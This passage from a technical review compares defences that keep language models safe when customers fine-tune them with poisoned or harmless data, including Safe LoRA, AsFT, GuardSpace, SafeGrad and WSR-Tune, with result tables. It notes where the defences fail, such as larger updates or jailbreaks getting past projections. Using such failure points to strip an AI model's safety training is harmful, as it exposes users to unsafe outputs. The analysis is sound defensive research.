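| Llama-3, ordinary LoRA | 4.637 | 94.85 | 5.85 |
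| Llama-3, SafeInstr | 1.11 | 3.64 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3, Safe LoRA | 1.10 | 6.36 | 5.05 |

On Llama-2, the corrected model scores almost the same as the original on all three measures, as one would expect if C had nearly deleted the update. On Llama-3, customer training had raised the MT-Bench score, and Safe LoRA removed that gain too. Llama-2 also had an attack success rate of 3.03% after full fine-tuning and the same correction. Deleting the update is a good outcome when the customer's file is purely harmful, but a provider could get the same result by refusing the job.

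The mixed-data test says more about the method because it includes a task to preserve. Hsu and colleagues added the 100 harmful examples to 1,000 dialogues with summaries. They measured the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries (Rouge-1). Each cell lists the overlap and then the attack success rate, both in percent:

| Treatment | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before customer training | 34.0 / 3.0 | 28.7 / 6.4 |
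| Ordinary LoRA, no harmful examples | 49.6 / 9.7 | 49.0 / 7.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA, mixed file | 50.7 / 45.5 | 49.4 / 20.6 |
| SafeInstr, mixed file | 50.2 / 10.3 | 48.9 / 8.5 |
| Safe LoRA, mixed file | 49.8 / 8.8 | 49.0 / 10.3 |

Safe LoRA removed most of the harm and kept the summaries almost as good. On Llama-2, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 matrices, or about 11%. Llama-3 needed about 35% of its matrices, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to its weaker alignment. Mixing in safety examples (SafeInstr) did about as well as Safe LoRA on both models. But after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca instructions, a much larger dataset, Llama-2's attack success rate was 80% with SafeInstr, 86.7% with ordinary LoRA and 6.7% with Safe LoRA.

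Gemma was harder to protect. Safe LoRA lowered the model's attack success rate on the mixed file from 93.3% to 32.4%, and the model's summary score fell from 50.0% to 46.5%.

Hsu and colleagues used Safe LoRA to correct 7 matrices in Llama-2 when 10% of the data was harmful, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%, and the attack success rate stayed between 8.8% and 12%. They don't say whether they used the same threshold in all three cases. If they chose each count separately, a provider would need to estimate how harmful a file is before it could reproduce the result.

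### SafeMERGE and the question of shrinking

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, reran Safe LoRA on four newer and older models, using the original code as a guide and tuning the threshold. They also proposed a different correction. SafeMERGE applies the same cosine test, but instead of multiplying a suspect update by C, it blends the update with one from a safety adapter:

ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_s

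The provider trains the safety adapter, ΔW_s, once, on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and can reuse it for every customer. The best values of α were usually between 0.6 and 0.9, so the customer's update keeps most of its weight.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned on two harmless tasks: GSM8K mathematics problems and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured harm as the percentage of unsafe answers to a set of prompts called DirectHarm, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Each cell lists this percentage and then task accuracy:

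| Model and task | Before | Ordinary LoRA | RESTA-Instruct | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mathematics | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-2, biomedical | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 8.1 / 64.5 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1, mathematics | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1, biomedical | 11.3 / 74.4 | 23.5 / 78.8 | 14.2 / 77.4 | 16.7 / 78.3 | 9.1 / 79.0 |
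| Qwen-2, mathematics | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2, biomedical | 18.2 / 73.6 | 26.0 / 79.6 | 17.6 / 78.5 | 19.5 / 82.8 | 8.5 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, mathematics | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 19.4 / 78.1 | 10.1 / 78.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, biomedical | 14.2 / 73.2 | 20.2 / 78.8 | 14.9 / 77.6 | 17.1 / 79.1 | 11.1 / 79.5 |

Safe LoRA preserved task accuracy well but repaired only part of the damage to safety, from about 24% to 83% depending on the case. The original Safe LoRA paper reported stronger results. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, Safe LoRA gave almost no protection on the sentiment task.

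SafeMERGE did much better on safety than Safe LoRA. On Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, the finished model was safer than it had been before customer training, so the safety adapter must have added to the original alignment. The comparison is therefore between a method that uses safety data and one that doesn't.

The results are also relevant to whether shrinking the update explains part of Safe LoRA's benefit. Shrinking could help for the same reason a proximal term does, and a provider could do it without V by halving the whole update after training.

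A direct test of whether the projection's change of direction matters would be to multiply each selected layer's update ΔW by the single number ‖CΔW‖/‖ΔW‖. The scaled update would have the same length as Safe LoRA's but keep the direction of the customer's original update. If it were equally safe, V would have helped only to choose the layers and how much to shrink their updates. Hsu and colleagues don't compare Safe LoRA with plain scaling, and no one else seems to have done so.

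The closest substitute in the table is RESTA-Instruct, which merges the customized model with the aligned one. Averaging the two models is the same as shrinking the update, because

(1 − a)(w0 + ΔW) + a·w0 = w0 + (1 − a)ΔW

RESTA-Instruct was safer but less accurate than Safe LoRA in all eight cases, which is consistent with plain shrinking being a strong baseline that needs to shrink the update less. On Qwen-2.5 mathematics, however, RESTA-Instruct was 12 points less accurate and less than two points safer, which suggests that Safe LoRA's choice of layers or directions has some value. The comparison is only approximate, because the formula Djuhera and colleagues give for RESTA-Instruct adds half the aligned model's weights instead of taking an average. Whether RESTA-Instruct is equivalent to plain shrinking therefore depends on what their code did.

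One experiment compared cosine similarity with the Euclidean distance between weights as ways to choose layers. With Euclidean distance, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1% and its harm score fell only to 17.4, compared with 78.5% and 8.8 with cosine similarity. That accuracy is far below the 73.8% the model scored before customer training, so choosing by distance did more than erase what the model learned from the customer's data. A bad merge may explain the drop, which makes the comparison a poor guide to the value of cosine similarity.

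### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

Safe LoRA applies its correction after training, so the customer's training can't adapt to it. AsFT (anchoring safety in fine-tuning) instead uses V during training. Its motivation is a variation on the safety basin described earlier.

Yang and colleagues moved the weights along two directions. One was V, and the other was a harmful direction, which they found by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful data. They then measured how far they could move each way before the model became unsafe:

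| Model | Along V | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The "narrow safety basin" is the set of points w0 + αV + βH that stay within the safety limit, where V and the harmful direction H are scaled to a standard length. The safe range of α is much larger than that of β.

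A provider can't know every harmful direction in advance. AsFT therefore treats everything outside V as potentially harmful and adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

L(w) + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

If C were a true projector, (I − C)ΔW would be exactly the part of the update outside V's directions, and movement within those directions would be unrestricted.

#### Does being at right angles to V make a direction harmful?

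Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to V, but the updates are no more orthogonal to V than chance would make them. Their average cosine with V across four harmful datasets was 0.00063. Two random vectors with N independent entries centred on zero have a typical cosine of 1/√N, which is about 0.00024 for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix.

Yang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.0085 for a random direction, more than ten times the figure for the harmful updates. They take this as evidence that V carries information about safety. However, 0.0085 is typical of random vectors with about 14,000 entries, and one weight matrix has nearly 17 million. The random direction or the averaging must differ from the simple case, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Comparing the harmful updates with updates from harmless customer data would be more useful.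 If those were just as close to orthogonal, a provider could not use the cosine to identify harmful updates.

A more basic objection is that being orthogonal to V is not enough to make a direction dangerous. Random directions are also nearly orthogonal to V, yet in the original safety basin work, Peng and colleagues could move a model a long way along them before it became unsafe. The harmful direction in the table has a short safe range because Yang and colleagues chose a direction that leads to harm.

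"Orthogonal" also means different things for the cosine and the penalty. The cosine is computed with V flattened into one long vector, while the projector projects onto the span of V's columns. With V = diag(0.3, 0.1), the update diag(0.1, −0.3) has a cosine of zero with V. But V's columns span the whole space, so the exact projector leaves this update unchanged and the penalty is zero.

#### What the penalty restrains in practice

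For speed, Yang and colleagues use Safe LoRA's faster form of the projector, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. The method probably wouldn't work with the exact projector, because when V has full rank, I − C would be zero and so would the penalty.

With the faster form, the penalty acts in every direction. In the running example, I − C multiplies movement by about 0.72 in one direction and 0.97 in the other. The penalty squares these factors, giving weights of 0.51 and 0.94, while an ordinary penalty on ‖ΔW‖² would have a weight of 1 in both directions. If the entries of V are small, C is nearly zero in most directions and the two penalties are almost the same.

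Much of AsFT's effect may therefore come from an ordinary proximal term that always measures distance from the aligned model. Unlike a penalty on the LoRA factors, this term measures the product BA, which determines the model's behaviour.

Yang and colleagues' ablation doesn't rule this out. They reversed the penalty so that it restrained movement along V, and harmful scores stayed high at every λ. But the reversed penalty, λ‖CΔW‖², has weights of only 0.08 and 0.001 in the example, so it may have failed because it was weak rather than because it restrained the wrong directions. A penalty on ‖ΔW‖² with a tuned λ would be a better control.

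The AsFT paper also tests a variant for models without a public base version, which uses harmful data to find harmful directions and penalizes movement along them. Averaged over five file sizes, the harmful score was 9.0, compared with 14.8 for ordinary training and 3.2 for standard AsFT. Restraining known harmful directions therefore protected the model less than standard AsFT, which restrains nearly all directions. Harmful directions found with one dataset may not cover those in others, but the result would also be expected if AsFT works by limiting how far the weights move in general.

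#### Results

The main comparison used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 examples from AG News, a task in which the model sorts news stories by topic. Training lasted ten epochs with LoRA at rank 8 and λ = 1. The columns in the middle give harmful scores at each harmful ratio p:

| Method | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Mean harmful score | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.4 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 21.5 | 83.3 |
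| Lisa, from the aligned model | 2.4 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 79.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 81.0 |
| AsFT | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 83.8 |

AsFT had the lowest mean harmful score and slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training. Its lead over Safe LoRA on safety comes entirely from the files with 20% harmful data (p = 0.2). Without that column, the means are 3.5 for Safe LoRA and 3.6 for AsFT. Most scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 test prompts. With that many prompts, differences of two or three points between low scores could easily be chance, but the 14-point gap at p = 0.2 is too large for that.

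AsFT's advantage in accuracy is more consistent, and it also did better on some harder tasks. When 10% of the data in a GSM8K file was harmful, the harmful score was 56.0 after ordinary training, 36.0 with Safe LoRA, 16.0 with Lisa and 14.4 with AsFT. Accuracy was 26.0% with AsFT, against 23.8% with ordinary training and 19.4% with Lisa. On sentiment, Lisa and AsFT were nearly equal.

As the customer's file grew from 500 to 2,500 AG News examples, AsFT's harmful score stayed between 1.6 and 4.0, while Safe LoRA's rose from 2.8 to 8.8 and Lisa's from 5.6 to 24.8. On Llama-3-8B, AsFT reduced the score from 73.6 to 15.2, which means about one answer in seven was still unsafe.

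AsFT wasn't very sensitive to λ. Harmful scores stayed low for values from 0.1 to 10, and accuracy dropped noticeably only above 10. This wide range is convenient for a provider with many customers. By contrast, Kim and colleagues got poor results from an ordinary distance penalty. But they trained all the weights on harmless instructions, so their result doesn't settle whether AsFT is in effect a distance penalty too.

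### CSULoRA: reducing components instead of discarding them

An exact projection removes everything outside the chosen directions, including things the customer wanted the model to learn. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) instead shrinks the parts of the finished update outside those directions by different amounts.

They first avoid the problem of a full-rank V by keeping only its strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of the sum of its squared singular values. A singular value measures how strongly V acts in one direction. This gives two true projectors. P_L covers the directions in which V changes a layer's output, and P_R covers the input directions V acts on. Safe LoRA restricts only the output side.

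The cutoff can matter a great deal. In the example V = diag(0.3, 0.1), the first direction accounts for only 90% of the total, so the 95% rule keeps both directions. Both projectors are then the identity, and the method changes nothing.

The two projectors split ΔW into four blocks:

| Block | Output directions | Input directions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_L ΔW P_R | Inside V's | Inside V's | Kept in full |
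| P_L ΔW (I − P_R) | Inside V's | Outside V's | Shrunk |
| (I − P_L) ΔW P_R | Outside V's | Inside V's | Shrunk |
| (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) | Outside V's | Outside V's | Shrunk |

The method looks for the update X closest to ΔW, subject to a penalty on the last three blocks:

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½Σ_b λ_b‖X_b‖²

The blocks are orthogonal, so the provider can solve for each one separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives X_b = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b). The penalty strength comes from the size of the block itself:

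λ_b = E_b/(E_in + 0.05E_total)

E_b is the squared size of the block, E_in is the squared size of the block inside V's directions on both sides, and E_total is the squared size of the whole update. A block barely changes if its E_b is small compared with E_in, while a dominant block shrinks a lot.

Suppose the four blocks, in the table's order, make up 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the update's squared size. The method leaves the 10% block unchanged, multiplies each 20% block by 0.43 and multiplies the 50% block by 0.23. This shrinks the update to 45% of its original length. If the whole update lay in a single block outside V's directions, the method would multiply it by 1/21, or about 0.05, so "soft" attenuation can nearly delete an update.

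The corrected update may need up to twice the original LoRA rank. To keep the adapter the same size, the provider replaces the update with the closest matrix of the original rank. This replacement can also remove a little of the block that the method is meant to preserve.

In their experiments, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 examples of instructions with checkable constraints and 1,000 unsafe examples. IFEval measures how often the answers satisfy such constraints, and the attack success rate counts AdvBench answers without a recognizable refusal. Each cell lists the IFEval score and then the attack success rate:

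| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before customer training | 73.6 / 2.7 | 76.5 / 2.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0 / 60.6 | 84.4 / 48.9 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.8 / 71.5 | 84.4 / 49.2 |
| SPLoRA | 81.2 / 52.3 | 86.8 / 50.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 / 62.1 | 85.1 / 4.0 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 / 1.7 | 85.8 / 1.4 |

CSULoRA brought the attack success rate below its starting value on both models. It kept about 60% of the improvement on the customer's task on Llama and all of it on Gemma. AlignGuard-LoRA, the Fisher-weighted method, gave no protection here.

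In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama with the same threshold of 0.5, the default in its released code. They also tried 0.35, which selected very few layers, but didn't report higher thresholds. Djuhera and colleagues found that the best thresholds for SafeMERGE's related test were between 0.6 and 0.8, so tuning Safe LoRA's threshold might have narrowed the gap on Llama. Even then, a provider would have to find a suitable threshold for each model, which is a practical drawback.

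SPLoRA removes the updates from the layers it scores as least safe. In this experiment, removing them from ten layers barely changed the attack success rate, which suggests that deleting the updates from a few layers isn't always enough to protect the model. Because CSULoRA also shrinks updates throughout the model, the experiment doesn't show how much of its benefit comes from its directions.

Its advantage over Safe LoRA on Gemma is about 14 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, in one training run. The refusal detector also doesn't measure whether an answer is harmful. The result on Llama is much too large for either problem to explain.

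All these methods also assume that V represents safety, but the same training taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Later experiments test how far safety can be separated from those abilities.

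## Projections built from activations and gradients

A provider can look for safety more directly by running the aligned model on harmful prompts instead of inferring safety from V. The activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers, show which directions the model uses for those prompts. The gradient of the safety loss shows which weight changes would make refusals less likely.

### The null-space constraint

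Fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to a layer's weights W, which changes the layer's output for an input h from Wh to Wh + ΔWh. The output is unchanged if ΔWh = 0, and the inputs that satisfy this condition form the null space of ΔW. A null-space defence restricts ΔW so that the layer's inputs from harmful prompts stay in that null space.

If the provider does this in every layer it trains, the token probabilities for the protected prompts stay the same, however far the weights move. The first layer's output doesn't change, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the last layer.

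Suppose a layer takes two numbers and produces a single refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is positive. The layer's weights are (2, 1), and a known harmful prompt gives the input h = (1, 0), so the score is 2. Customer training produces the update (−3, −10), which would lower the score to −1. The provider multiplies the update by

P = I − hhᵀ

This removes the part along h and leaves (0, −10), so the score for h stays at 2.

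A new harmful prompt gives the input (0.99, 0.14), about 8 degrees from h. Its score was 2.12 before customer training, and the projected update lowers it to 0.72. If the update were twice as large, the score would be −0.68 and the model would comply, although the known prompt would still score 2.

The change in the layer's output is at most ‖ΔWP‖ × ‖Ph‖, the size of the projected update times the size of the part of the input that lies outside the protected directions. The projector doesn't limit the size of the update, so a provider may still want to limit how far the weights move from their original values.

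### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, apply this constraint to LoRA and call the method GuardSpace. For each layer, the provider takes these steps:

1. Run the aligned model on harmful prompts and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. An eigenvalue of zero means that none of the collected inputs has any component in that direction.
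3. Build the projector P from the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues.
4. Find the parts of W that contribute least on harmful prompts. To do this, factor WXXᵀ, keep the 128 components with the smallest singular values, and undo the multiplication by XXᵀ. These parts give the starting adapter, B0 and A0.
5. Freeze W − B0A0P and train A and B, with the adapter contributing BAP.

The total update is ΔW = (BA − B0A0)P. It is zero at the start of training, and multiplying it by any of the collected inputs always gives zero.

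This projector has a rank problem, as does the exact projector in Safe LoRA. Zhang and colleagues use 520 prompts to build P. If each has at least eight tokens, X has more than 4,096 columns. In a Llama-2-7B layer with 4,096 inputs, those columns would normally span every direction, so XXᵀ would have no zero eigenvalues and there would be no room for training. In practice, the provider has to treat small eigenvalues as zero, so even the collected prompts get only approximate protection. The fourth step, by contrast, needs every eigenvalue to be nonzero because it inverts XXᵀ, so the method adds a small amount to the diagonal until the inverse works.

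#### Results with poisoned files

The main tests follow AsFT's experimental setup. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on 1,000 GSM8K math examples, with a share p replaced by harmful ones. The model scored 2.4 before customer training.

| Method | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 24.5 |
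| Safe LoRA | 8.8 | 22.8 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | 23.8 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 24.3 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 25.9 |

GuardSpace's score hardly depends on p, probably because the harmful examples have little influence on training. A token's effect on the adapter is proportional to Ph, the part of its activation that the projector lets through, and this part is close to zero for a harmful prompt. At p = 0.1, GuardSpace also lowered the harmful score from 30.0 to 3.2 on Qwen-2-7B and from 50.0 to 2.8 on Gemma-2-9B.

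The small lead in accuracy is less informative because GuardSpace trained adapters of rank 128 while the other methods used rank 8, which gave it 16 times as many trainable parameters per matrix.

Nearly all the protection comes from the projector. With the projector and an ordinary starting adapter, the harmful score at p = 0.1 was 5.2. With the special starting adapter and no projector, it was 52.0, almost as bad as ordinary LoRA. Starting an adapter in directions that don't matter to safety doesn't keep it there, because training can move it anywhere.

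A few hundred prompts were enough to build the projector. The harmful score was 24.8 with 120 prompts and between 4 and 6 with more than about 220. Prompts from three different collections gave similar results. The test prompts were unseen, so the protected directions seem to cover many harmful requests beyond the collected ones.

### SaLoRA

An earlier method, *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025), puts the projector on the output side of the layer to preserve the features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. After ordinary LoRA training, a simple classifier trained on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat's features lost more than 10% of its accuracy in every layer, so the training had moved those features.

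SaLoRA works as follows:

1. Run the aligned model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers, and collect each layer's outputs.
2. Take the 32 strongest directions in those outputs as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Run the model on some of the customer's examples, find the strongest output directions for that task, and build the starting adapter B0A0 from the main components of W within those directions.
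4. Train the adapter through the fixed matrix I − UUᵀ.

The total update is

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)(BA − B0A0)

SaLoRA removes only the part of ΔWh that lies along the protected output directions, so ΔWh can still be nonzero. Suppose a layer's outputs on harmful prompts lie along (1, 0), and customer training would add (−3, −10) to one of them. SaLoRA adds (0, −10) instead. The first coordinate stays the same, but the second changes, so the next layer receives a different input. GuardSpace would add nothing. SaLoRA's projector also applies to harmless inputs, so training on the customer's task can't change their outputs along the 32 protected directions either.

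Li and colleagues trained four models on harmless Alpaca instructions and tested them on AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for adapters of rank 32:

| Model | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 31.7 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
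| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 |

SaLoRA didn't reduce task performance. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.3% with SaLoRA and 60.5% with ordinary LoRA. Without its special starting adapter, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA. The preparation took 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours for training.

These tests favoured the method. The customer data was harmless, and Li and colleagues built U from 70% of AdvBench and took the test requests from the other 30%, so the test requests probably resembled the protected ones.

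Later groups had much less success with SaLoRA. In the GuardSpace experiments, Zhang and colleagues found it consistently worse than every other defence in their setup and left it out of their comparison. Kim and colleagues, who developed the WSR-Tune method described below, compared it with ordinary LoRA in 11 settings, and SaLoRA had the higher attack success rate in nine. Both groups used harder tests than the original ones. The GuardSpace experiments poisoned the customer's file, and most of the attacks in the WSR-Tune experiments were jailbreaks, which disguise the request and may produce activations outside the protected directions. A provider therefore can't assume that the original results will hold under other conditions.

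### SafeGrad

GuardSpace uses the same projector for every customer. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead checks every training step against the provider's safety data.

At each step, the provider computes two gradients: g for the customer's loss and s for the safety loss. If g·s is negative, SafeGrad makes the same correction as A-GEM, one of the continual-learning methods described earlier:

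g′ = g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s

Otherwise it keeps g. Unlike A-GEM, SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, updating the weights with g′ + ρs, where ρ is 1 by default.

#### A numerical example

Let g = (2, −3) and s = (1, 2). Their dot product is −4 and ‖s‖² is 5, so

g′ = (2, −3) + 0.8 × (1, 2) = (2.8, −1.4)

This is at right angles to s. Adding s gives a final gradient of (3.8, 0.6).

Now suppose the customer's file contains more harmful data, and the customer's gradient doubles to (4, −6). With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step changes the safety loss by about these amounts:

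| Gradient used | g = (2, −3) | g = (4, −6) |
|---|---|---|
| g alone | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| g + s | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| g′ + s | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second row shows roughly what happens when a provider mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning file, as in SafeInstr. This works until the customer's gradient outweighs the safety gradient. The projection works however large the conflict between the two gradients is, at least for a small step.

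#### Results at higher harmful ratios

Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 SST2 sentiment examples, with 100 safety examples for the defences that need them. PTST trains without a safety system prompt and adds one when the model is in use. The middle columns give harmful scores:

| Method | p = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
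| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

When 5% of the data was harmful, SafeInstr did as well as SafeGrad. At 25%, the highest proportion tested, SafeInstr's harmful score rose to 37.5, while SafeGrad's hardly changed. SafeGrad also kept mean harmful scores below 6 on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and below 4 on news topics and mathematics.

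The two gradients conflict more as the share of harmful data in the file rises. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 between them on a clean file, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with 100%.

#### How much the projection contributes

Besides using the projection, SafeGrad differs from SafeInstr by computing s from the KL divergence between the aligned model's outputs and the current model's on harmful prompts, rather than from the loss on fixed refusals. With 10 safety examples, the KL version had a harmful score of 4.6 and the version trained on refusals had 31.5. At p = 0.2, with 100 examples, the scores were 4.4 and 11.7.

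SafeGrad also uses a batch of safety data at every step, so it needs far more safety data than SafeInstr. A provider could add the same KL gradient at every step without projection, but Yi and colleagues don't report that control. Their results show that the whole method works well, but not how much of the benefit comes from using projection to remove conflicts.

The KL version of SafeGrad has no effect at the start of training, because the model is still identical to the aligned one and the divergence and its gradient are therefore both zero. It takes effect only after the model has started to drift from the aligned model.

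AdamW, the optimizer used in these experiments, also weakens the guarantee because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If it scaled (2.8, −1.4) to (1, −1), the dot product with s would be −1 instead of 0, and the step would raise the safety loss again. Adding ρs leaves some margin for this.

SafeGrad's main drawback is that a provider would need more GPU resources for every job. Compared with ordinary training, the KL version used 3.8 times as many, measured as GPU memory multiplied by time, and the version with fixed refusals used about twice as many.

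### Protecting several directions, or a loss limit

SafeGrad protects the average safety loss over a batch, so it can miss a conflict with a single prompt. Suppose two harmful prompts have safety gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the customer's gradient is (1, −3, 2). The average safety gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and SafeGrad's projection gives (2, −2, 2). A training step with this gradient still makes the model less likely to refuse the second prompt.

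Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, a different group from the one behind GuardSpace, propose a method called SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning). It collects the main directions of the safety gradients in a matrix U. When the customer's gradient conflicts with safety, SPF replaces it with

g′ = g − UUᵀg

In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 2), which affects neither refusal. SPF also removes the first component, which would have made the first refusal more likely, so it discards more of the customer's gradient than SafeGrad does.

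This is practical only if safety gradients occupy few directions. In the SPF experiments they did, while customer gradients spread over many more, and a single example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. *Understanding and Preserving Safety* also proves that training on the customer's task still converges while the drift in safety stays bounded. In tests, SPF recovered nearly all of the original safety, even when the customer's file was adversarial.

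*Safety at One Shot* (2026) likewise reports that one general refusal example gives nearly the same gradient direction as a full safety dataset. This may be partly because refusals tend to open with the same few words, whatever the request. The result does not show that one example covers all the ways a model recognizes a harmful request.

SPF and SafeGrad report different results on harmless data. SPF found that the safety and task subspaces often conflict, while SafeGrad measured a slightly positive cosine on a clean file. The safety-aware probing result on Alpaca is closer to SPF's, with substantial overlap between the directions that help the customer and those that cause harm. The type of task may explain the difference, because SafeGrad's measurement probably comes from sentiment labels, its default task. If so, a file of labels would rarely trigger SafeGrad's conflict test, but a file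 of general instructions often would.

*SPARD* (2026) sets a limit on the safety loss instead of testing for a conflict. After each step on the customer's data, it moves the weights back into a region where a linear approximation of the safety loss stays within τ. If the loss is L_safe after the customer's step and its gradient there is s, the shortest such correction is to subtract

max(0, L_safe − τ) × s/‖s‖²

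With τ = 0.5, a loss of 0.7 and s = (1, 2), the correction is (0.04, 0.08), which lowers the predicted loss by 0.2. SafeGrad checks only the direction of each step, so small errors could add up over a long job. SPARD would detect them once the loss exceeded τ.

#### OASIS

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed *OASIS*, the Orthogonal and Adaptive Safety Alignment Strategy, in response to a weakness in defences such as Vaccine, which perturb the model during its original safety training. On four models and three tasks (sentiment, news topics and mathematics), they report a harmful score about 60% lower than that of competing defences, with stable task performance. Readers can't tell from this relative figure how safe the models were, since a fall from 50 to 20 and a fall from 5 to 2 are both 60%. A provider that builds a defence into the original safety training has to choose the protected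 directions before seeing any customer's gradients, whereas SafeGrad and SPF can respond to the customer's file.

### WSR-Tune: changing coordinates before freezing

Freezing the weights that matter most to safety has the same weakness as elastic weight consolidation, which rates each weight separately. In the earlier example, where the safety loss was 50(x + y)², freezing x doesn't solve the problem, because moving y by 0.1 still raises the loss to 0.5. Now use the coordinates

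a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2

The loss becomes 100a², so the provider can freeze a and let b move freely.

WSR-Tune, by Kim and colleagues, applies this idea to each weight matrix (WSR stands for "weight space reparameterization"):

1. Run the aligned model on harmful prompts with refusals, and collect the layer's inputs in a matrix H.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ and use them as the columns of a matrix U.
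3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. Multiplying by Uᵀ recovers W, so this step doesn't change the model.
4. For each entry of W̃, add up the absolute size of its gradient over the safety examples.
5. Freeze the 10% of entries in each layer with the largest totals, and train the rest on the customer's data.

Freezing entries of W̃, as WSR-Tune does, is closely related to the null-space constraint. Freezing a whole column would force ΔWu = 0 for the corresponding direction u, across every output of the layer. WSR-Tune selects entries separately for each output, so it can protect a direction for the outputs where it matters to refusals and leave it trainable for the others.

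#### The freezing comparison

Kim and colleagues first tested the idea on a Llama-2-7B model with safety training. They averaged the attack success rate over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a refusal keyword.

| What the provider freezes | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the ordinary weights | 34.0 |
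| 30% of the ordinary weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the ordinary weights | 18.4 |
| 10% of the entries in the new coordinates | 14.7 |

Freezing a tenth of the entries in the new coordinates protected the model better than freezing half the ordinary weights. The advantage was much smaller on the official chat version of Llama-2-7B. With nothing frozen, the rate was 20.8% and mathematics accuracy was 41.2%. Freezing the most important ordinary weights lowered these to 9.2% and 40.4%, and WSR-Tune lowered them to 6.9% and 39.0%.

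Even the gap between 9.2% and 6.9% may be partly noise. In one check, Kim and colleagues also reordered the rows of W̃ and flipped the signs of some. The result is mathematically equivalent, so it shouldn't affect which entries the method freezes or how they train, yet the attack success rate rose 1.5 points, from 6.9% to 8.4%.

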